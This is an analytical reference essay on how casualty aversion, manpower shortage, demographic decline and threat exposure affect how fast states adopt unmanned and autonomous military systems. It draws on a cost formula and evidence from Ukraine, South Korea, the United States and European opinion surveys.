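# National conditions that speed the adoption of autonomous military systems

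## What counts as adoption and which national conditions are compared

Unmanned military systems are vehicles and weapons with no person aboard, including aircraft, boats, submarines and ground robots. Remote operators steer some of them, and software steers others. States have adopted them at very different speeds. Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. South Korea plans to cut the troops at its border guard posts from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI-enabled surveillance, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The United States, which spends far more on defence than both countries together, committed a little over $115 million to ground robots in its 2026 fiscal year, and is spending nearly $25 million on a single batch of about a dozen vehicles. Many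 other rich countries have few ground robots and little AI-enabled surveillance.

Wealth and engineering skill therefore leave much of the difference in adoption between countries unexplained. Four conditions might account for the rest: how much a country's leaders fear losing soldiers, whether the army is short of them now, whether the young population is shrinking, and how exposed the country is to attack. Testing these explanations requires a careful definition of adoption, because a country can order more robots than any other and still leave nearly every decision to people.

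### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A remotely controlled system is one that a person steers throughout its task. A familiar example from Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies using the view from its camera, often straight into the target. Although nobody is aboard, one FPV strike still takes a team of three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

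An automated system needs no steering because it follows instructions set in advance. A Shahed-type attack drone, in its basic form, flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch and explodes there, regardless of what has changed at that spot since. An autonomous system carries out a stated task without a person steering it and adapts to what its sensors detect. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a flying bomb that searches an area for the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the crew need not know the radar's exact position before launch. Although its software is primitive by present standards, the Harpy is autonomous because no person picks the particular radar that it hits.

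The most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised systems, where a person can stop an attack but the weapon does not need permission to start one. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that uses terminal guidance, software that steers it over the last stretch of flight after the operator has picked the target, is therefore semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not, so a drone ordered to hit that formation is semi-autonomous, while one ordered to hit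 any tank of that model is autonomous.

The directive is of limited use for comparing countries because it excludes unarmed platforms and its definition of an autonomous weapon system may change. Supply robots and border cameras are a large part of what armies are adopting, but a ground robot that drives itself to a trench with a load of water does not count as an autonomous weapon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The CSIS analysts want the term to cover command software that assigns targets to other machines, which would mean a country could acquire an autonomous weapon system by installing a program.

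Autonomy is also a matter of degree. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a given weapon is fully autonomous, and describes a spectrum instead. It is hard to place a whole machine on that spectrum, because a mission consists of several tasks (finding the way, recognising an object, choosing a target, deciding when to strike) and software may do some of them but not others. One example is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while each drone could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal, rank targets using its camera, and detonate by itself on impact. The drones were therefore autonomous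 in flight, but only partly so in choosing what to attack.

A weapon's degree of autonomy can change without any change to the machine. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly run an entire mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, so its users choose to operate the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon.

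Outsiders can rarely check such settings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are vague about what their targeting software does and whether anyone has used it in combat without supervision. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, shows how much assessments can differ. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous in 2025. The CSIS analysts write in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy, though Russia is the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Sorting countries into those with and without autonomous weapons would require settling a dispute like this for nearly every country. It is more practical to ask which tasks a force has handed over to machines, and how often.

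### Five stages of adoption

Adoption means uptake by a state's forces, and it has five stages. A state is in *pursuit* of a system when it announces, funds or develops one. *Acquisition* starts with a signed contract or a delivery. *Fielding*, in the directive's sense, means making a system available for operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count. *Mass use* means units rely on the systems routinely and in large numbers. The last stage is *delegation*, when the force lets the machine make a decision that a soldier used to make.

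Countries rank differently at different stages of adoption. South Korea ranks high on pursuit. The Star's *Seoul to boost drone power* (2026) reported a plan to acquire more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, as well as AI-based swarms. On ground robots, Ukraine is far ahead of the United States in acquisition and further ahead in mass use. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. The outlet is part of the Ukrainian government's fundraising effort and has reason to report large numbers, but even half that figure would be mass use. The United States has also fielded some machines. The Marine Corps recently converted an artillery unit into its first battalion with unmanned missile launchers.

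The order of Ukraine and the United States may reverse if they are ranked by autonomy. Ukraine's ground robots are cheap and often remotely controlled, while American programmes aim to build vehicles that keep going when the radio link fails. That aim counts only as pursuit. The American company Overland AI won contracts worth more than $34 million in August and September 2026 for robots that breach obstacles by themselves, which counts as acquisition. Neither is evidence that an American unit has delegated any task to such a robot in combat.

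The stages also need not occur in a fixed order. Israel delegated the choice of target to the Harpy some thirty years before any army used ground robots by the thousand, while Ukraine has reached mass use on the ground with comparatively little delegation. Large orders do not guarantee mass use. Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but that the lack of standard models across manufacturers makes them difficult to operate at scale. A claim that some condition "speeds adoption" is therefore incomplete unless it names a stage. For example, a shortage of soldiers might well lead to mass use of remotely controlled machines without affecting delegation.

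### The four conditions and how to measure them

| Condition | Definition | Usual measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty aversion | The political or moral cost that a state's leaders attach to losing their own soldiers | Opinion surveys; what leaders say, decide and spend | People answer questions about imagined wars |
| Manpower shortage | A present gap between the soldiers a force needs and those it can recruit or conscript | Unfilled posts | The government sets the number of posts |
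| Demographic decline | A long-run fall in the number of people of military age, foreseeable from past births | Size of the cohort that reaches military age each year | Cohort size leaves out fitness, exemptions and willingness to serve |
| Threat exposure | How likely, near and severe an armed attack on the state is, up to and including a war under way | Past military disputes and attacks | An attack that deterrence prevented leaves no trace |

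Officials often run manpower shortage and demographic decline together. In The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026), the shortage in question is a "looming" one, which follows from a low birth rate. That is demographic decline. The minister, Ahn Gyu-back, began with about 118,000 newborns in 2023, a figure that fits the number of boys, and arrived at around 160,000 conscripts, down from 220,000 in 2025. The result is larger than the birth cohort, presumably because it counts everyone in uniform at one time. South Korean conscripts serve for about a year and a half, so one and a half cohorts overlap, which gives

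118,000 × 1.5 = 177,000

men at most, before exemptions. Stars and Stripes cites a forecast of 100,000 eligible men a year by 2045, which is lower because it refers to a yearly intake. Mixing the two kinds of figure would make the decline look far steeper than it is. Either way the government has long notice, since boys born in 2023 will not reach conscription age until the early 2040s.

A manpower shortage can develop within months, even in a country with many young people, if losses mount or too few people volunteer. An ageing country can avoid one for years by lengthening service, drafting women or accepting a smaller army. South Korea's active force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, but that fall alone does not show how many posts were vacant, because the number of posts can fall too. Autonomous systems can also reduce the measured shortage that led to their purchase,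 for example if sensors take over a stretch of border and the army cuts 16,000 guard posts. A researcher who surveyed countries afterwards would find many machines and few vacancies, and might wrongly conclude that shortage has nothing to do with adoption.

Casualty aversion is how strongly leaders want to avoid losing troops, and the number of dead and wounded is a poor measure of it. Leaders who dread losses keep their troops out of ground combat, so a very averse state may have almost no casualties. A state may also have many casualties because its leaders care little about losses, or because an invasion left them no choice but to fight. Ranking countries by deaths could therefore roughly reverse their order of casualty aversion.

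Researchers can measure casualty aversion more closely with surveys that ask whether respondents would support an operation at different numbers of expected deaths. They can also look at the resources leaders are prepared to commit to saving troops. After a US F-15E fighter went down over Iran on 2 April 2026, the effort to recover its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. An effort of that size is stronger evidence than a speech, though the wish to deny Iran two prisoners must explain some of it. If survey answers and leaders' behaviour disagree, the definition gives priority to leaders' behaviour, because public opinion affects adoption only as far as it influences them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to wage an offensive war, which assumes that casualty aversion exists.

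Threat exposure is the broadest of the four conditions because it combines likelihood, distance and severity. Two countries may have the same number of past disputes even though one has argued over fishing grounds and the other faces an army within artillery range of its capital. An ongoing war is the highest level of exposure, and it also changes the other conditions. Casualties create shortages of soldiers, and the population may become more willing to bear losses that it would never have accepted in an expedition abroad.

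### Few countries and overlapping causes

If each of the four conditions is rated high or low, there are sixteen possible combinations but few countries to compare. *Weapons of choice?* (Woodhams 2018), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites civil-society counts of over twenty states with armed drones. The later stages of adoption include only a few armies at war and a handful of disputed cases of delegation. Most of the sixteen combinations have no example, and one country that does not fit can overturn a pattern.

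The conditions also occur together. Ukraine is at war, short of soldiers and ageing. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates and a hostile neighbour with a very large army, and either could equally explain its border sensors. A better test would compare South Korea with a country that is ageing just as fast but feels safe, or with one that faces an equal threat but has recruits to spare. Such countries exist, but they differ from South Korea in many other ways, some of which also affect adoption. Woodhams cites a 2017 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz in which a state's type of government, technological capacity and threat environment all help to determine how likely it is to acquire armed drones.

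Governments also tend to announce adoption before it happens. South Korea's defence minister presented the border plan on 7 April 2026. Three weeks later, The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported that the military held around 500 of the 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI software, that it believed it needed. The 50,000 are for military AI in general, so the border sensors could go ahead with fewer. But The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology* (2024) had described a similar plan for some front-line outposts more than two years earlier. The Pentagon has been no faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that it would shortly announce a command for autonomous warfare. In December, two months after Hegseth formally proposed the command, *Internal Pentagon memo sets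 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on deadlines for settling its form.

Some of this is ordinary delay. Woodhams adds that states may overstate the capabilities of undemonstrated systems for political ends, and that secrecy hides other programmes altogether. These two errors need not cancel out. A government with too few recruits has a motive to promise robots, both to reassure its voters and to discourage an enemy, so announcements will tend to cluster in the countries where the theory predicts adoption. Evidence from the pursuit stage is therefore likely to make all four explanations look stronger than they are, especially demographic decline, because a government that sees its shortage coming twenty years ahead has more time to make announcements.

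## Why scarce or highly valued soldiers lead to machines

Armies that are short of soldiers and those that fear losing them both have a reason to buy machines, but they need different machines. The arithmetic economists use to explain why factories buy robots shows the difference.

### The adoption rule for firms

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, ask why industrial robots have spread fastest in ageing countries. In their model, each industry has a range of production tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Where a suitable machine exists, firms in industry *i* adopt it if

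W / A(i) > P_M

W is the wage of a production worker, A(i) is that worker's productivity relative to a machine, and P_M is the rental price of a machine. W divided by A(i) is the cost of having people do one machine's worth of work. If the wage is $3,000 a month and one worker does as much as one and a half machines, A(i) is 1.5 and that cost is $2,000, so the firm automates if it can rent a machine for less.

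As people of the right age for manual work become scarcer, firms bid up their wages, and machines that used to be too expensive become worth buying. Higher wages also lead inventors to develop more machines for work that only people could do before, because those machines become more profitable. Acemoglu and Restrepo find both effects in data on ageing countries.

The rule does not fit an army unchanged because it leaves out danger. Civilian workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs, so their wages already reflect some of the risk. A state with conscription can pay a front-line soldier no more than a clerk, and when it runs short of soldiers it can draft more instead of raising pay. To apply to an army, the rule therefore needs a separate value for the loss of a soldier and a measure of scarcity that does not depend on pay.

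### A military version

The version below is this reference's own, not Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Take a post that an army has to keep running for a month, such as a supply route to a forward trench. If n soldiers do the work, the monthly cost is

n(w + pV)

where w is the cost of one soldier for a month, p is the chance of losing that soldier within the month, and V is the cost that the state attaches to the loss. If a machine does the work equally well, the cost is

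kP + m(w + qV)

where k is the number of machines that the army loses in a month, P is the price of each, m is the number of operators, and q is the monthly chance of losing an operator. The operators work further from the enemy, so q is lower than p.

The cost of a soldier, w, includes more than pay. It includes upkeep, whereas robots need no food, no water and no logs for a shelter, as a Ukrainian remarks in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. It also includes the burden on people who serve against their will, which Rohlfs estimated in *The Economic Cost of Conscription* from responses to the Vietnam draft. In a shortage, it includes the work the soldier would have done at another post that is now empty. So w can rise steeply while a conscript's pay stays the same.

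Some invented inputs show how the two costs compare. The post needs four soldiers at $3,000 each, with a 5% monthly chance of loss. The machine needs four operators, whose chance of loss is 0.5%, and the army loses two machines a month at $15,000 each. If the state puts the cost of a loss at $500,000, the soldiers cost

4 × (3,000 + 0.05 × 500,000) = $112,000

and the machine costs

2 × 15,000 + 4 × (3,000 + 0.005 × 500,000) = $52,000.

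| Cost of a soldier (w) | Cost of a loss (V) | Operators (m) | Soldiers, per month | Machine, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $500,000 | 4 | $112,000 | $52,000 |
| $3,000 | $50,000 | 4 | $22,000 | $43,000 |
| $15,000 | $50,000 | 4 | $70,000 | $91,000 |
| $15,000 | $50,000 | 1 | $70,000 | $45,250 |

In the first case, the machine saves $60,000 a month even though it ties up as many people as before. With the lower value of V, soldiers are $21,000 cheaper. Raising w to $15,000 to represent a shortage doesn't change that gap, because it adds $48,000 to the cost of both options. The machine becomes cheaper only when one operator can do the work of four.

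The reason is easier to see if the condition for choosing the machine is rearranged:

(n − m)w + (np − mq)V > kP

The first term is the labour saved and the second is the value of the losses avoided. If the machine needs as many people as it replaces, the first term is zero and a shortage of soldiers does not affect the choice. The second term is still positive, because the operators are safer than the soldiers were. Remote control can therefore satisfy a government that fears casualties, but one that is short of soldiers needs machines with fewer operators, which autonomy makes possible. Jamming is a separate reason for autonomy. A machine that needs more people than it replaces becomes less attractive as the shortage gets worse.

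A saving smaller than four to one can be enough. At $15,000 a soldier, the machine with two operators costs $60,500, less than the soldiers' $70,000. The formula also shows how much extra an army should pay for autonomy. In the shortage, going from four operators to one saves $45,750 a month, or $22,875 for each of the two machines lost. With soldiers at $3,000, the same software is worth only $4,875 a machine.

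Each of the four national conditions raises a term in the formula. Casualty aversion raises V, and a manpower shortage raises w. Demographic decline raises the w that a government expects in future, which matters for equipment that takes years to develop. Threat exposure raises p and usually the number of posts. Because p multiplies V, replacing soldiers brings little gain to a state that dreads losses but faces no fighting, or to a state at war whose leaders place almost no value on soldiers' lives.

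Losing machines can cancel these gains. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*, reports that robots which used to complete 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines. Suppose a post needs eight supply runs a month. It would use up about 0.6 of a robot at the old rate, or $9,000 at the invented price. The robot would then roughly break even with soldiers at $3,000 each and V at only $50,000. The post would use up two or more robots at the new rate, and soldiers would clearly be cheaper. The enemy's weapons endanger soldiers too, so p has presumably risen along with k.

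### How many people an unmanned system needs

How far unmanned systems relieve a personnel shortage depends on their operator ratio, the number of people, including support crew, needed to run one machine in use. This ratio is very high for large American aircraft. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 paper with funding from the drone maker General Atomics, gives the staffing of a "combat line" of four Predators or Reapers, which keeps at least one aircraft over the target day and night. Each line needs 49 people at a base at home and 59 at an airfield closer to the war. These 108 people include 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators, who work the cameras.

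The count leaves out the analysts who study the pictures. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, each Predator patrol needs 52 of them, which would bring the total to 160. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the total at about 170 for the Predator and about 260 for the larger Global Hawk. CSIS argues that analysts do not belong in the comparison, since a crewed aircraft carrying the same sensors for the same hours would need just as many. That is right when judging whether a drone replaces people, but an army short of analysts still has to find them.

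Automatic take-off and landing could remove the six pilots and sensor operators at the forward airfield. Even if software replaced every pilot and sensor operator, 82 of the 108 people would remain, most of them maintainers. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by a Pentagon advisory panel, warns against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's job without changing the work around it. It attributes heavy staffing partly to the Pentagon's rush to send remotely operated prototypes to war, when their designers had given little thought to which decisions a computer could make. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* argues that systems meant to reduce the need for operators require more people to support them.

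The paradox is overstated if output is measured in hours flown. A Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year at its peak, against 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance aircraft, and CSIS found that its personnel costs per hour were considerably lower. But commanders used the saving to order more surveillance. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in the 2017 fiscal year, about six times as many as all crewed surveillance aircraft combined, and the number of people doing this work did not fall. Unmanned aircraft also created a manpower shortage of their own. In September 2019, 20% of the Air Force's posts for drone pilots and 28% of those for sensor operators were vacant.

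Small drones eliminate most of the maintenance, since many never come back, but they still need crews. Resilience Media lists a navigator, a technician and guards alongside the pilot in a typical FPV team, and estimates that using 19,000 FPV drones a day, Ukraine's production target, would take tens of thousands of trained specialists. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Richard Drake writes that armies using remote control achieve about one person per drone at best, and he regards human attention as the bottleneck. Not every spare soldier can serve as a pilot. Matlack and Gill (2026) cite an estimate that up to 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill and adaptability. If good pilots are scarcer than infantry, the formula should give operators a higher w than the soldiers they replace, and remote control then does even less to relieve a shortage.

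The best evidence that autonomy can reduce the number of operators needed per drone comes from Ukrainian bomber drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how Lasar's Group, a drone unit, assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets are 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Route-planning software handles the flight, and the pilot connects to each drone for a few minutes to line up the strike. Because the flights are staggered, one person can do work that used to take five. The software takes over navigation, but a person still decides whether to attack. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, applies the same idea to reconnaissance drones, which fly to their observation point and back on their own while the pilot only turns the camera.

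Autonomy also costs money. Sine Engineering's chief executive estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a night FPV drone with terminal guidance. The company argues that one swarm drone could replace up to ten simpler ones in hard missions, which would save both money and pilots. But the company sells autonomy modules, so it has an interest in making this claim, and the case would be much weaker if each swarm drone replaced only two.

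Progress is slower on the ground. Cratered dirt roads are hard for an autopilot, and robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross only short stretches without a radio link before the operator takes over again. An officer of Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told the same outlet that automated launch of interceptor drones from ground robots increases the number of people needed. Slow machines also occupy their operators for longer. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes an evacuation near Pokrovsk in which a robot took 12 hours to fetch one wounded soldier, travelling about 12 kilometres each way. If someone has to steer throughout, a trip like that can fill more than one shift. It is justified more by the danger to a rescue party, which is p times V, than by any saving of labour.

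### What armies have paid to save a soldier's life

Crews are easier to count than the value that a state puts on a soldier's life. Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi (2024), in *The Military VSL*, report that the Pentagon has no standard figure, although modern research on the subject began largely with military studies at the RAND Corporation, including work on saving Air Force pilots. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from the pay that people demand for a small extra risk. If a worker wants $110 more a year for a job that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is

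110 × 100,000 = $11 million.

The three economists use studies of civilian workers to recommend how much the Pentagon should spend to prevent a death in the American forces. They recommend $11.8 million in 2021 dollars, and their estimates range from $3.2 million to $27.6 million when they adjust for pay grade and income. The Pentagon's actual spending may differ from these figures.

The economist Chris Rohlfs and several colleagues have tried to infer the value the army placed on soldiers' lives from its choice of equipment. *Reducing Risks in Wartime Through Capital-Labor Substitution* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) compares American divisions on the Western Front in the Second World War. Units with many tanks cost more but exposed fewer men to fire than units with many troops. The extra cost of a tank-heavy force, divided by the deaths it avoided for the same military result, gives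 the cost per life saved. In 2009 dollars, this was between $0 and $0.5 million for infantrymen and between $2 million and $6 million for armoured troops. Young men of the time valued their own lives at $1 million to $2 million. The figures reflect the army's own valuation only if planners were actually weighing money against deaths.

In the wars after 2001, the U.S. Army replaced vehicles that cost about $50,000 with better-protected armoured trucks at $170,000, and then replaced some of those with heavier ones at $600,000. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, tracked casualties in a sample of battalions as the new trucks arrived. For infantry units, the first replacement cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved, with their preferred estimates below $7.5 million, a common value of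 a statistical life at the time. The second did not appreciably reduce deaths further, though spending on the heaviest trucks reached $35 billion in three years.

The second replacement had to prevent many deaths to justify its cost. Over three years, one of the heaviest trucks cost about $435,000 more than the vehicle it replaced, and the army had up to 8,500 of them in the theatre, so the extra cost came to as much as $3.7 billion. At $7.5 million a life, the trucks would have had to prevent about 490 deaths. The army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month there, so 490 deaths would be about two in every five over three years. The trucks arrived in a relatively safe period, when p in the formula had already fallen. Rohlfs and Sullivan found suggestive evidence that the trucks would have been worth the money during heavier fighting.

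Gayl (2013) objected in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* that the study ignored how soldiers died, how well each vehicle survived attacks, and when units had asked for the heaviest type. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that they had measured total casualties in each unit, not casualties per attack, and that their estimates held up under many different sets of controls. This answers the charge that the results depend on one choice of method, but the range of $1.1 million to $24.6 million is still wide enough to fit almost any view of how much the army valued its soldiers.

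Even the low American figures for recent wars are far above the $500,000 in the invented example. With V at $11.8 million, an army could pay up to about $1.06 million for each of the two machines it loses every month, with four operators and no saving of labour. With V at $50,000, the limit is $4,500. This may partly explain why American ground robots cost around $2 million each while Ukraine buys cheap ones by the thousand. The United States may buy so few because p is close to zero outside a ground war.

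The evidence from Ukraine consists of single cases rather than estimates. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back. At the example's price of $15,000 each, the six would have cost $90,000, but that total doesn't measure how much his commanders valued his life, because they might have sent twenty if necessary. Each time they sent another robot, the earlier ones were already lost, so the decision shows only that they thought the chance of saving him was worth one more.

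### Armies do not minimise costs as firms do

The wartime estimates suggest that the US Army did not spend as carefully as the reasoning above requires. It paid at least four times as much to save one more man in an armoured division as in an infantry division, so moving some money from armoured to infantry divisions would have saved more lives at no extra cost.

Firms adopt cheaper methods because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors, but an army in peacetime faces no such pressure, and its officers have made their careers with the existing equipment. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the US Army's slow adoption of tanks between the world wars to conservatism among senior officers and to budget cuts. Drones met similar resistance. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war zone had been "like pulling teeth" because people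 were "stuck in the old way of doing business", according to the opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2016.

The resistance affected crews as well as purchases. The Air Force modelled its drone squadrons on those of crewed aircraft and required every pilot to be an officer, a rule dating from 1948. The US Army let enlisted soldiers fly its own version of the Predator, which had point-and-click controls and automatic landing. CSIS notes that the services justified the difference by their missions, since the Air Force flies over wider regions. But national conditions cannot explain why two services in the same country, with the same public and labour market, chose different operators and degrees of automation for similar aircraft.

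The usual reply is that an army that doesn't do what it should will suffer for it in war, and there is good evidence for this. In September 1943 the US Army cut its standard armoured division from 390 tanks to 263, and Rohlfs and colleagues find that the change lowered costs with little increase in deaths. A later enlargement of the airborne divisions prevented many deaths at a low cost. Gates set up a task force, and the Air Force produced a plan for 50 drone combat lines by 2011 and 65 by 2013.

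But the pressure of war increased the number of drones more than it changed how the Air Force staffed them. Congress had to pass a law for the 2017 fiscal year requiring the Air Force to use significant numbers of enlisted operators, and in 2021 the service had still not announced plans to let them fly the Reaper, which had most of the vacancies. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan never threatened the survival of the United States, so it could tolerate the waste. An army defending its own territory has much less time to correct such a mistake. The cost rule should therefore predict adoption best among countries fighting for survival and worst among safe, rich countries, where soldiers may be scarce and highly valued for years before the services change what they buy.

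## Casualty aversion and the evidence that it drives adoption

According to the best-known explanation for early adoption, voters punish leaders for soldiers' deaths, so elected leaders look for ways to fight without risking soldiers. Unmanned systems offer one, so democracies adopt them before other states do. In terms of the cost formula, elections raise V, the cost a state attaches to losing a soldier. The argument fails if any of its steps fails, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

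### The democratic argument

In *Killer drones*, the German political scientists Sauer and Schörnig (2012) count 34 countries with medium or heavy drones, based on the 2011 edition of *Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. Of these, 24 scored at least 6 on Polity IV, an index of regime type that runs from -10 (strongly autocratic) to 10 (strongly democratic). Sauer and Schörnig give two reasons to expect democracies to be unusually averse to casualties. Elected leaders lose support as deaths mount, and liberal states hold that every individual, soldiers included, has rights that the state must respect. The second reason could influence a government even if voters paid no attention to the war.

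The count is weak evidence, because rich countries are more likely to be democracies and more likely to be able to afford drones. Sauer and Schörnig anticipate this objection and reply that every defence budget is limited, so countries still have to choose what to buy. In 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turned to drones that were slower and easier to detect. This decision shows that the army wanted drones enough to give up a better aircraft, but it does not show that an autocracy with the same money would have kept the helicopter. Only a comparison of regime types that holds wealth constant, such as a regression, could show that.

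Avoiding casualties is only one of the attractions of drones that Sauer and Schörnig describe. Drones also seem cheap, which suits governments that would rather spend on other things in peacetime, and precise, which suits governments that want to obey the laws of war. If democracies did adopt drones first, any of these attractions could be the reason.

The argument is a special case of an older one about military equipment in general. In 2001 the political scientist Erik Gartzke asked whether democracies expect casualties to be more harmful to them than to other states, and prepare for war accordingly. A state with that expectation should buy more equipment and rely on fewer soldiers, long before any fighting starts. Caverley gives a different reason for the same preference in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). He argues that the median-income voter likes an army with a lot of equipment because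 the rich pay most of the bill, whereas an army with a lot of soldiers might need the voter's own children.

If voters punish leaders for any soldier's death, a democracy should protect professionals and conscripts alike, but if voters mainly object to burdens they bear themselves, it should protect conscripts and let others take the risk. Caverley's account of the French war in Algeria fits the second pattern. Between 1955 and 1957, the number of French troops there rose from 180,000 to 450,000 and annual spending rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion, so spending per soldier roughly tripled, from about $760 to $2,440. Many of the new troops were conscripts, but the army largely kept them out of the fighting. It relied on a mostly professional reserve, much of it from the Foreign Legion, and on Algerian recruits, who made up 90% of the units that policed the countryside.

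Caverley also assembled new data on how much equipment states have per soldier. In *Analyses of arming and war*, Caverley (2014) uses these data to study whether well-equipped democracies act more boldly abroad. This does not establish whether fear of casualties led states to buy the equipment, which includes everything from tanks to ships.

Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, a set of reviews of Caverley's book, doubt that the median voter has this much influence. Lake points out that studies of taxes and welfare have found little support for the economic model, in which poorer voters use elections to shift costs onto the rich, and asks why it should work better for defence. He also thinks the model implies the opposite behaviour in autocracies, where rulers who depend on the rich would tax or conscript the poor and prefer armies with many soldiers and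 less equipment. If so, democracies should still be ahead in replacing soldiers with equipment, even if their voters are no more humane than anyone else.

### How much voters mind

Research that Sauer and Schörnig review finds that deaths reduce public support for a war mainly when people regard them as unnecessary or in vain. Democratic publics accept heavy losses in a war for national survival, but far fewer in a war of choice, such as a humanitarian intervention. Voters' casualty aversion should therefore speed adoption much more in countries that send expeditions abroad than in a country under invasion. It is unlikely to explain why Ukraine has more ground robots than any other country.

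Polls from the Vietnam War suggest that even in a war of choice the effect takes time to develop. In a July 1967 Harris poll cited by Caverley, only 44% of Americans felt that the war had affected their personal lives, and those who did were more likely to mention inflation than casualties. Asked what troubled them most about the war, 31% named casualties or killing. By March 1968, after heavy American losses in the Tet offensive, 44% named American casualties. Elizabeth Saunders, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that the median voter in most rich democracies pays little attention to foreign policy, which leaves leaders room to act until losses become hard to ignore.

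Almost all the survey research on drones and casualties comes from the United States, but Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, ran a survey experiment on 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Everyone read an invented news report in which al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and tried to bomb an airliner belonging to the respondent's country. The rest of the report varied at random. Some respondents read that their government planned to attack the bases with paratroopers, others read that it planned to use missiles fired from drones, and a third group read the drone plan with an added statement that none of the country's military personnel "would be placed at risk". Respondents then rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should), and rated how likely it was to get any of their country's personnel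 killed.

| Plan in the news report | Support (1 to 7) | Expected likelihood of own deaths (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with the reminder about risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Respondents slightly preferred drones to paratroopers. The difference of 0.23 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Alparone and colleagues call "potentially negligible". Most of it came from Poland, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The reminder made people expect fewer deaths but did not significantly increase their support. Alparone and colleagues suggest that casualty aversion may be mainly an American phenomenon, a legacy of Vietnam and the many American wars since.

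The result for the reminder is less informative than it looks. Suppose that the whole preference for drones came from casualty aversion. Expected deaths fell by 1.08 points between the paratroopers and the drones, and support rose by 0.23, or about 0.21 for each point. The reminder lowered expected deaths by another 0.53, so it should have raised support by

0.53 × 0.21 = 0.11 points.

The observed rise was 0.06. If the five versions of the report (two more dealt with civilians) had equal numbers of readers, each had about 1,100, and the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 0.18 points, so the experiment could not have reliably distinguished a difference of 0.11 from zero. It does show a small preference for drones in these countries, whatever the cause, and this is more damaging to the democratic argument. The argument expects voters to care most in a war of choice,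 such as retaliation against terrorists in a distant country.

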